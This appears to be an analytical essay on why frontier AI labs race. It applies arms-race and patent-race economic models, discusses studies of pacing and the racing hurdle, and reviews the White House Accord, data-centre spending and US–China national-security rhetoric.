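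More rivals can push a stable race into the runaway case. Smith notes that among three countries, every pair may be stable while the three together are not. Suppose three labs each react at 0.4 to each of the other two, against a burden of 0.5. Any two of them alone would be stable, but with all three, each lab's total reaction is 0.8 and the race becomes a runaway. Britain reacted to its rivals' combined strength in this way before 1914, when its policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. But if each lab watched only its fastest rival, a third lab would change nothing. Most talk of an AI race is about the leader, which suggests that labs watch only the fastest rival. If they respond to the whole field instead, new entrants could explain why the pace has risen.

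Richardson's evidence points to the runaway case. He compared the defence budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together grew from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Assuming that reaction and burden were the same for both alliances, he found that the yearly increase rose in almost a straight line with the total, at a slope that puts reaction above burden by about 0.73 a year. The line crossed zero at about £195 million, which Richardson took as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances could just have offset. Spending in 1909 was slightly above that amount.

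Richardson's equations fit strikingly well, but the fit rests on four data points. A deeper problem, according to Smith, is that growth of this shape can equally come from processes inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from two countries responding to a third. Smith also reports that later researchers found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

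### What a runaway race runs into

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. Richardson suggested that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. A race between AI labs would run into shortages of money, chips and talent well before either outcome.

Rivalry does little to relieve the shortages of chips and talent in the short run. If chipmakers can supply only so many chips a year, labs that bid against one another raise the price and divide the same total. A researcher who moves from one lab to another speeds up the second and slows down the first. Over several years, high prices give chipmakers a reason to build more factories, so bidding can increase the supply of chips, but only while the labs can keep paying.

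AI labs get their money from customers, parent companies and investors, most of whom want a return. How much the labs can spend in a runaway race therefore depends on how large people expect the prize to be. Once the race reaches its limits, those limits set its speed. Rivalry explains why the labs use all the money and chips they can get, but the supply of chips and the hopes of investors explain how much they can get.

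### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Richardson's equations describe, in his words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) instead models two firms that think carefully about what to do. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (flat-out racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds.

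A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until it rises to their level. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The first effect is larger, so both firms earn more if both advance.

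Here pacing means that the firms advance only as fast as the threshold does. In an invented example, racing raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10% a year, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any height above the threshold. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. If the risk is below 5% a year, racing leaves each firm better off even when both do it, so no agreement to pace can last.

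A leader whose rival will race whatever happens faces a different sum. Slowing to the threshold costs it 10 points of its own growth and avoids the danger only until the rival catches up. It prefers to race as long as the risk is below 10%. Between the two boundaries, both patterns hold themselves in place:

- below 5% a year, racing is the only stable outcome
- from 5% to 10%, racing and pacing are both stable
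- above 10%, pacing is stable and endless racing is not

In the middle region, firms again face the assurance game. The table shows the value of each course of action, in years of current profit, to firms that discount future profits at 25% a year. The last two columns apply the same formulas to a firm with no rival.

| Yearly risk | Two firms, both race | Two firms, both pace | One firm, races | One firm, paces |
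|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 8% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 12% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

At 3%, a firm races with or without a rival. At 8%, a firm without a rival still races, although two firms might manage to pace. In the model, rivalry never makes a firm race if it would have paced alone. This follows from the assumptions that a firm's own capability raises its profit and that development costs nothing, which give each firm a strong motive to race even without a rival. The model is good for explaining when two profit-seeking firms can restrain each other, but it can't show that rivalry is enough to make them develop AI quickly.

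As the lead comes to matter more than anything else, the damage from a racing rival gets closer to the gain from racing. Two firms that race together then gain less and less, and the lower boundary, above which pacing is stable, falls towards zero. Racing would still be stable at any risk below 10%, but pacing would be stable at almost any risk. The more the contest is about position alone, the more easily the firms can settle on a slow pace, provided they both expect it.

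Faster safety research also makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the two risk boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. Firms facing a 3% risk could then pace, whereas before they could only race.

A leader can lose little by trying to slow down. In one case from Fudenberg and Koh, where the risk is in the middle region, a leader slows to the threshold and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.340 in the model's units, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival also slows, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival will reciprocate is above roughly one in six. These numbers depend on a small lead, a fairly high risk, and a rival that can see the leader slow down. Even so, they cast some doubt on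 the view that slowing alone is hopeless.

Rivalry does have an effect of its own in the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh ask how far firms push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. If the firms can see each other, they stop somewhere between two points. The nearer point is where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the start. The further point is where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to quit.

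The two points are further apart when profit depends more on relative position. When firms split a prize according to how good their technology is, the points are about 1.9 and 3.5 under one set of the paper's parameters, so rivalry could carry the technology over 80% further. When better technology only lowers the cost of producing ordinary goods, the points are 0.51 and 0.59. In the model, both firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop, so it can help explain how far the race goes but not how fast.

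### Guarding against what rivals hide

A defender of the strong form can object that these hypothetical labs know too much about their rivals. A real lab sees only what its rivals release, so it may sensibly prepare for the worst. If all labs do so, they may all speed up even without a prize to win.

Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how suspicion of a rival's intentions can spread until everyone arms. Suspicion that rivals are hiding capability works differently and has less effect than it might seem to. In the earlier example, three labs each tolerate a six-month lag. If each lab thinks its rivals may be hiding two months of progress, it lets itself fall only four months behind what it can see, and three equal labs can still all go at speed 1. But if each suspects eight hidden months, it has to stay two months ahead of what its rivals have shown. The three labs can't all do that at once,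 so their speeds climb.

Hidden progress drives a race by itself only if labs suspect that their rivals' hidden lead is larger than the lag they would accept. Labs release models every few months, which limits how much progress they can plausibly hide, unless a company holds back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a lab would accept only a very short lag, a much smaller suspected lead is enough to make it race.

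The Cold War offers a real case of planning for the worst. Robert McNamara became U.S. Secretary of Defense in January 1961, after an election campaign in which a supposed Soviet lead in missiles had been a major issue. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he and his deputy took three or four weeks to find that the United States was ahead. He remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

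Knowing that the United States was ahead did not make Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cautious about spending. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reproduces a conversation from December 1962 in which he advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". He was guarding against errors in the estimates and wanted confidence in the deterrent. If each side builds double what the other's forces seem to require, its reaction to the other can outweigh the restraint imposed by cost, which leads to a runaway arms race in Richardson's model.

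By September 1967 McNamara was publicly warning against the action-reaction cycle that worst-case planning feeds. Yet in the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) still held that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". He added that it was in a sense irrelevant whether the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, since the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended. That is closer to an independent American motive than to a reaction. Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense a decade later, observed that the Soviets likewise built up both when the Americans built up and when the Americans slowed down.

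Underestimating a rival is also less dangerous for a lab than for a nuclear power. The country may not survive, while the lab loses customers, staff or influence for a time. Unless the lab believes that whoever builds superhuman AI first will control what follows, doubling its estimate of the rival does it more harm than underestimating the rival would.

Hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to keep. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm's newest capability stay private until it deploys the model some time later. A firm can then agree to pace, race in secret during the delay, and keep the resulting lead after the other firm finds out. With the invented numbers above and a risk of 8% a year, pacing holds with a delay of up to about four years. At 6% the limit is about one year, and it falls to zero as the risk nears 5%, below which pacing fails whatever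 the delay. Above 10%, pacing holds however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR. Anthropic and OpenAI made this kind of commitment in September 2026, when they promised to let evaluators in.

More openness could do harm, however, if it is only partial and the firms hardly trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that isn't sure its rival is rational can wait for proof that the rival has stopped before it stops too. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting, so both may wait. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about a one-in-twelve chance of being rational, and rational firms can no longer stop together once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 periods. They can stop again only once the delay falls below about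 0.6 periods, when stopping first becomes safe enough.

### When a short lag grows

The other reply is that a lab can't count on staying six months behind. If a small lag turns into a large one, a lab is safe only when it is level with its rivals or ahead of them, so it will respond to the first sign that one has sped up.

A short lag is a warning of a longer one only if being behind itself slows a lab down. Suppose the capability of both labs grows by the same percentage each year. The absolute gap between them widens every year, but a lab that starts six months behind stays six months behind. But suppose the second lab loses customers and researchers because of its lag, so that it grows at 40% a year (continuously compounded) while the leader grows at 50%. The lag then lengthens by about 2.4 months a year and reaches a full year after two and a half years. A lab in that position has good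 reason to treat a six-month lag as a warning.

When a lag grows over time, a slow pace is fragile, because even a small lead matters and labs can't rule out that a rival has one. The three labs are still content at speed 1 while they are level and believe that they are. If something disturbs them, they accelerate as much as their money, chips and talent allow. Compounding and secrecy together are probably the best argument for a race with no pacesetter, but they explain why labs might run at their limits better than they explain how high those limits are.

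It also matters why a lag compounds. If a laggard slows because it loses customers and revenue, it is afraid of losing the prize, and the explanation is partly commercial. If it slows because its rivals have better AI to help with their research, the same advantage would speed up a lab with no rivals.

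## The commercial explanation: racing for a prize

A lab that is ahead can win customers, charge more and raise money on better terms. The commercial explanation is that labs race because they want these gains, and that rivalry matters only because a rival could take them first. Economists have studied races like this since the 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize.

### Several firms chasing one patent

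*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms competing to develop an invention, where the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm decides how much to spend on research. Spending more raises its chance of success at any moment, but the date of success is still random.

A firm with rivals may lose the prize if it slows down, whereas a lone firm would only have to wait longer for it. Each firm also ignores how its effort reduces the others' chances of winning. For a given number of firms, each therefore spends more than would be best for all of them together. Loury also found that too many firms enter the race.

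In Loury's model, adding firms brings the invention forward, even though each firm spends less with every rival after the first. Loury's firms pay for their research once, at the start. Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changes one assumption by adding a running cost that firms pay until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more as rivals join, partly because it expects to pay the running cost for a shorter time.

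In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 and money loses value at 10% a year. Quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its chance of success at any moment, and a firm that spends 16 would take two and a half years on average to succeed if no rival succeeded first.

| Firms | Yearly spending per firm, running costs | Average wait | One-off spending per firm | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
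| 1 | 5.4 | 52 months | 9.3 | 39 months |
| 2 | 12.9 | 17 months | 12.3 | 17 months |
| 3 | 16.7 | 10 months | 10.5 | 12 months |
| 5 | 20.0 | 5 months | 7.6 | 9 months |

If three firms with running costs each spent the same as a lone firm, one would succeed after about 17 months, because three attempts would be under way at once. The risk of losing the prize makes each firm triple its spending, which cuts the wait to 10 months. If the prize were worth 50, each of the three would spend 4.3 a year instead of 16.7. With no prize, no firm would spend anything, however many rivals it had.

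AI labs commit to data centres years ahead, but they also pay salaries and rent computing power month by month. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a new lab makes the existing ones spend more or less.

### When the laggard gives up

In a race with several stages, even a tiny lead can end the race if luck plays no part, because a follower that can't overtake has no reason to keep spending. Luck keeps the follower in the race, but Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader still makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) reached a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

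A firm that is behind in a race has more reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes two ways this can happen. Research may pass through separate steps, so a firm that is behind at one step can overtake at the next. Firms may also see each other's efforts only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Both conditions seem to fit AI, where new techniques can change which company leads and companies hide their unreleased models.

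Experiments give the theory mixed support. In a laboratory test also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way Harris and Vickers predicted. The results of *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* fit the theory better, as players who were level tried hardest, then leaders, then followers.

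If labs are racing for a commercial prize, the pace should be highest when they are level. A lab that falls behind may ease off once the prize looks out of reach, and the leader can then ease off too. A lab that only wants to keep up should instead work harder the further it falls behind.

### What an incumbent has to lose

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that this result assumes the monopolist has no fear that a rival will invent first, and shows that such a monopolist can gain more than a competitive firm when the invention is a new product.

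Suppose a company earns 10 a year from its old product and would earn 14 from a better one. A newcomer with no old product to replace would gain 14 if it took the whole market, but the company would gain only 4. Now suppose that if the company does nothing, a newcomer will launch the better product, earn 9 and leave the company with 3. Launching first is then worth 14 − 3 = 11 to the company, more than the 9 the newcomer would earn. The threat nearly triples the company's gain from launching, although the better product still earns 14.

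The best commercial argument that rivalry has a large effect of its own is that a lab without rivals would mostly be replacing its own models, and might wait. Google might have been slow to offer a chatbot that answers questions directly, because it earns much of its money from advertising beside search results, but the prospect of someone else offering one gives it a reason to act sooner. But the threat has this effect only because there is a business worth protecting.

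### A model of labs racing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, combines a race for a prize with the hazard externality. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. More capability research ends the takeoff period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe.

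Each lab's payoff is

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*Π* × *p* + *B*),

where

- *H* is the cumulative hazard, averaged over all the labs, and e^(−*H*) is the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab's stake
- *T* is the month in which the lab arrives at the end of the period, and *r* is the monthly rate at which it discounts later gains
- *Π* (capital pi) is the prize, the value of commercial leadership
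- *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize
- *B* is what the lab is worth without the prize

A lab's chance *p* of winning the prize depends on who arrives first and by how much. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* (kappa) measures how much arriving early matters. In Gan's main case *κ* is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

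Suppose that *N* labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. If every lab took an extra month, cumulative hazard would fall by *V*. If one lab delayed alone, the hazard would fall by just *V*/*N*, because each lab produces one *N*th of it. That lab would lose *r* by getting its money later, and its chance of winning would fall by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*. Multiplying this fall by the prize, *Π*, and dividing by the lab's whole stake, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives a loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

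The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so the hazard falls by the full *V* and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The hurdle is then only *r*.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and half the value at stake in the prize, the racing hurdle has three parts:

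- 0.25% for discounting (*r*)
- 0.50% for the hazard externality, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds ((*N* − 1)*r*)
- 7.5% for the contest (*κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.075 × 2 × 0.5)

The total is 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. A racing lab therefore refuses to delay by a month unless the delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
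|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months the labs have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so even the 0.06% share under the common rule is more than their entire original stock.

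The contest term contains both *N* − 1 and *π*, so it disappears if there is no rival or no prize. A single lab would face the same hurdle as the industry under a common rule, and would take 69 months. Three labs without a prize would take 55 months. The period falls to 18 months only when there are both rivals and a prize. In this model, rivalry increases the effect of the prize but has little effect without one.

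A defender of the strong form might reply that *Π* could stand for whatever a lab loses by being behind, not only money. But then how strongly a lab wants to be ahead is a separate cause, and the speed of development in the model depends heavily on it. If the prize's share *π* falls from one half to one quarter, with everything else fixed, research drops from 50% of computing power to 8%.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also race harder as their number grows, but they share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each lab in Gan's model has its own. Gan's result depends on how an extra lab affects the danger. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may put a smaller share of their resources into research as their number grows, although the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

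### Who gets the credit when causes multiply

Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the risk from racing. Without the contest, the prize goes to a lab at random, whatever its speed. Without the hazard externality, each lab takes into account all the danger that its own research adds, instead of a third of it.

| | Speed helps to win the prize | Prize does not depend on speed |
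|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds** | Hurdle 8.25%, risk 75% | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% |
| **Each lab counts all the hazard it adds** | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

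The order matters because counting only a third of the hazard triples the effect of every other reason to hurry, including the contest. The contest adds 7.5 points to the hurdle when the externality is present and 2.5 points when it isn't. The extra 5 points exist only when both are present, and no fact about the labs shows which of the two to attribute them to. Averaging is a reasonable convention for dividing them, but the resulting 65% doesn't measure the effect of removing the contest.

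The answer also depends on how dangerous the takeoff period is. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, for an average of 44%. When labs face less danger, a weaker contest is enough to make them put half of their computing power into research, so Gan's method finds a weaker contest.

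Both parts of the gap require rivals, because a lone lab has nobody to beat and bears all the risk it creates. The 65% figure therefore divides the effects of rivalry between fear of losing the prize and indifference to the risk borne by other labs, rather than dividing the credit between rivalry and profit.

### Where the contest's strength comes from

Gan infers the strength of the contest from an assumed speed, with each lab putting 50% of its computing power into research, rather than measuring it. At that speed, a month's delay would cut the hazard by about 8.25%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 points of this, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 points to the contest. Those 7.5 points therefore include the effect of any other motive for speed.

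Different assumptions can produce the same speed without a contest. If labs discounted the future at 2.75% a month, or 33% a year, as impatient investors might, the hurdle for three labs would be 3 × 2.75 = 8.25%. They would move at the same speed even with nothing to gain from beating one another. The same would happen if the discount rate stayed at 0.25% a month but each month saved were worth another 2.5% to a lab for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as earlier revenue, belief in the technology or government pressure.

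Under a pact, the labs would then agree to delay only while each month of delay cut the hazard by at least 2.75%, so a common rule would lengthen the takeoff period to about 37 months instead of 69. Someone who saw only the 18-month race couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is also an assumption. The figures therefore show how strong a contest would have to be to produce that scenario if the labs had no other motive. If the risk is below about 12%, the model produces the scenario without a contest, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past a 50% research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but these are not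 estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers. With four labs, each puts 95% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. A real lab that did this would soon run out of money. Including revenue could slow the labs, since serving customers uses the same chips, or speed them up, since better models sell better and the income pays for more chips.

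Whether a lab would hurry without rivals also depends largely on how much it can earn from each improvement along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone firm still races when the danger is low, because its profit grows with its capability. Gan's model leaves out such earnings until the takeoff period ends, so a lone lab has little reason to hurry.

The prize also has no effect on the supply of chips in the model, although in reality investors pay for chips because they hope to profit. If a common rule held research at a tiny share for years, investors might stop paying for so much computing power, and the takeoff period could last longer than 69 months. A smaller prize could slow the labs in the same way.

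### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of safety control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
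- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. It doesn't mention how fast the companies develop their models. Gan therefore concludes that it will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own research share, and the racing hurdle stays at 8.3%. Writing the four layers into law would not change this.

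The audits might still make development safer. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing would fall from 75% to 54%. In the model, the labs respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall further if they did not. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel a quarter to a third of the gain.

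A promise by one lab to slow down would achieve more than the accord, which doesn't address speed, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% research share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds every lab. Gan finds that the pressure would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead, and all the labs would slow to the pace of a common rule. In practice, publication comes with a delay, leaves some research secret and helps foreign rivals.

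Gan reads the accord's text correctly but may understate its possible indirect effects. In the model, each lab knows how fast the others are going, but real labs don't. Outside auditors who see the newest models could make it easier to check a later agreement, and the companies have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord does not require them to publish audit results, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

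### How much money is at stake

The size of the prize is easier to observe than the strength of the competition, though the labs' revenue figures are rough. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year, and both come from unnamed sources rather than audited accounts. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain. The Business Times had put it at just over $40 billion in mid-August, less than seven weeks earlier, so the sources may have counted different things.

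The companies that build the data centres plan to spend far more than this. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots*, put the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at roughly $700 billion. Google alone planned $185 billion, more than its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. The plans have since grown. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. By the end of July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

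The two labs' run rates add up to less than a fifth of the $725 billion. The spending isn't necessarily wasteful, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but it depends on future revenue and on the decisions of a few companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found heavy capital spending at fewer than half a dozen technology firms among the more than 500 companies they studied.

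### Defence or demand

Investment is defensive when a company would prefer that nobody invested, but invests because others will. Suppose a company earns 150 from its existing business, and a data centre costs 100 and brings in 30 of new income. If rivals build and the company doesn't, its existing business shrinks to 60. If it builds too, it keeps the 150 and ends up with 150 − 100 + 30 = 80. So it builds, although it would have 150 if nobody built. If the data centre brought in 120 of new income, the company would build with or without rivals, and an outsider couldn't tell from the construction alone which case applied.

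Executives have given reasons of both kinds. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and added that surplus capacity would still be useful to the company. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went further in a podcast interview in September 2025, saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk. These statements fit the defensive view, since both men accepted that their companies might spend too much. But they also imply a belief about the prize, that being early is worth an enormous amount.

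The strongest evidence for real demand is that customers have wanted more than the labs could supply. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times in the first quarter. If that rate is compounded, they roughly tripled in three months. A company that can't meet demand has a reason to buy chips even without a rival.

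Demand from other businesses is growing more slowly. Yu and colleagues used annual reports to rate how deeply large American companies had adopted AI. In 2025, 11% had built it deeply into their operations, and another 10% used it in production. The combined 21% was up from 5% in 2022, but technology companies accounted for two-thirds of it. Companies with more AI had higher profit margins, after a dip in the early stages of adoption, but not higher revenue per employee. These figures end in 2025, so they don't include the surge that Amodei described.

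Some of the demand also comes from inside the industry. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes circular financing deals among the main companies. A chipmaker might, for example, invest in a lab that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The sale is real, but it doesn't show demand from outside the industry. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They find that revenue supports the valuations of the largest infrastructure companies better than those of private model developers or speculative data-centre projects.

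Kuhle offers a third account, in which companies overspend because the value of a model rises exponentially with its capability. Each extra point of capability is worth more than the last, so a company invests as much as it can borrow, even without a rival. Rivalry has a separate effect when part of a company's income comes from being better than average. If half of its income does, half of what it gains from an extra point of capability is taken from other companies, and companies invest more than is good for them as a group. But Kuhle assumes exponential returns for AI by analogy with human wages, and offers no evidence that AI models earn money in the same way.

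The evidence favours a mixture of motives. Defensive motives probably explain more of the spending at companies such as Google and Meta, which have large businesses to protect, than at Anthropic, which in early 2026 could not keep up with demand from its customers. Whichever motive matters more, the companies would spend much less if there were little to win or lose. But spending on data centres doesn't speed up development in proportion, because chips used to answer customers' questions aren't training the next model. Demand speeds up development mainly by paying for more chips and by rewarding the lab with the best model.

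That reward may shrink. CNAS sees great uncertainty about how much of the market will go to cheap AI that is "good enough". If customers stopped paying extra for the best model, a head start would be worth less, and *κ* in Gan's model would fall. With the same three rivals, halving *κ* would cut the share of computing power that labs put into research from 50% to 8%, and the takeoff period would last 29 months.

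## The national-security explanation

Companies compete for customers and profit, but governments have their own reason to want fast AI development. Many officials expect the country with the best AI to become the strongest, militarily and economically. According to the national-security explanation, this expectation drives the pace because it leads governments to remove obstacles for the labs, buy their products and see any restraint as helping a foreign rival.

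The case is strong because rival states can rely so little on one another. A government can hold two companies to an agreement, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. A state also has more to lose than a lab by falling behind. Its leaders would rather prepare for too much than too little, as McNamara did with missiles, and they may push their labs forward even if the labs would prefer to slow down.

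American officials make this argument openly, and Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", with "dominance in this global race" as its main goal. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

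President Trump repeated the argument when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In a November television interview, summarised in the Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He said he didn't mind guardrails but opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position". On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

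The Chinese government describes the same contest as a matter of cooperation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their own. This position suits China, whose labs give away many of their models and would gain if the world relied less on American ones. Commentary in the Chinese state press is blunter. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites experts in the *Global Times* who think Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going.

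### Three roles for a government

A government that talks like this could affect development speed in three ways:

- it sets the pace, if labs would go more slowly without its money, orders or demand
- it permits the pace, if labs choose their own speed and the government declines to limit it
- it supplies an argument, if companies point to a foreign rival to keep regulators away

The American government's most obvious way to set the pace of AI development is to fund it, but it provides little of the money. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it paid all four in full within a year, the $800 million would equal about 0.1% of the $725 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Later or secret contracts may be larger, but the total would have to be about 90 times as large to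 reach a tenth of that investment.

The state may play a larger role in AI development in China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes American innovation as driven by private investment and Chinese innovation as following state plans. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investment commentary, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the comparison is rough because Chinese government funds also invest. But China doesn't set the speed of the frontier, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI.

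The order of events also counts against the government as pacesetter, at least for the acceleration of 2024.

| Date | Government | Labs and their investors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order adds safety reporting requirements | |
| April 2024 | | The best ECI scores start to rise almost twice as fast |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1, the first reasoning model |
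| October 2024 | Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI | |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Private investors announce the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | |
| 2026 | | Four companies plan to invest 77% more than in 2025 |

Capability growth sped up before either the memorandum or the Action Plan, while the main federal policy on AI was adding requirements. The government's effect on spending is harder to judge. Spending jumped in 2026, after the Action Plan, so official encouragement may have contributed, but Google's chief executive had called under-investing the greater risk a full year before the plan. Companies can also act on a policy they expect, which would make the government's influence look smaller than it was.

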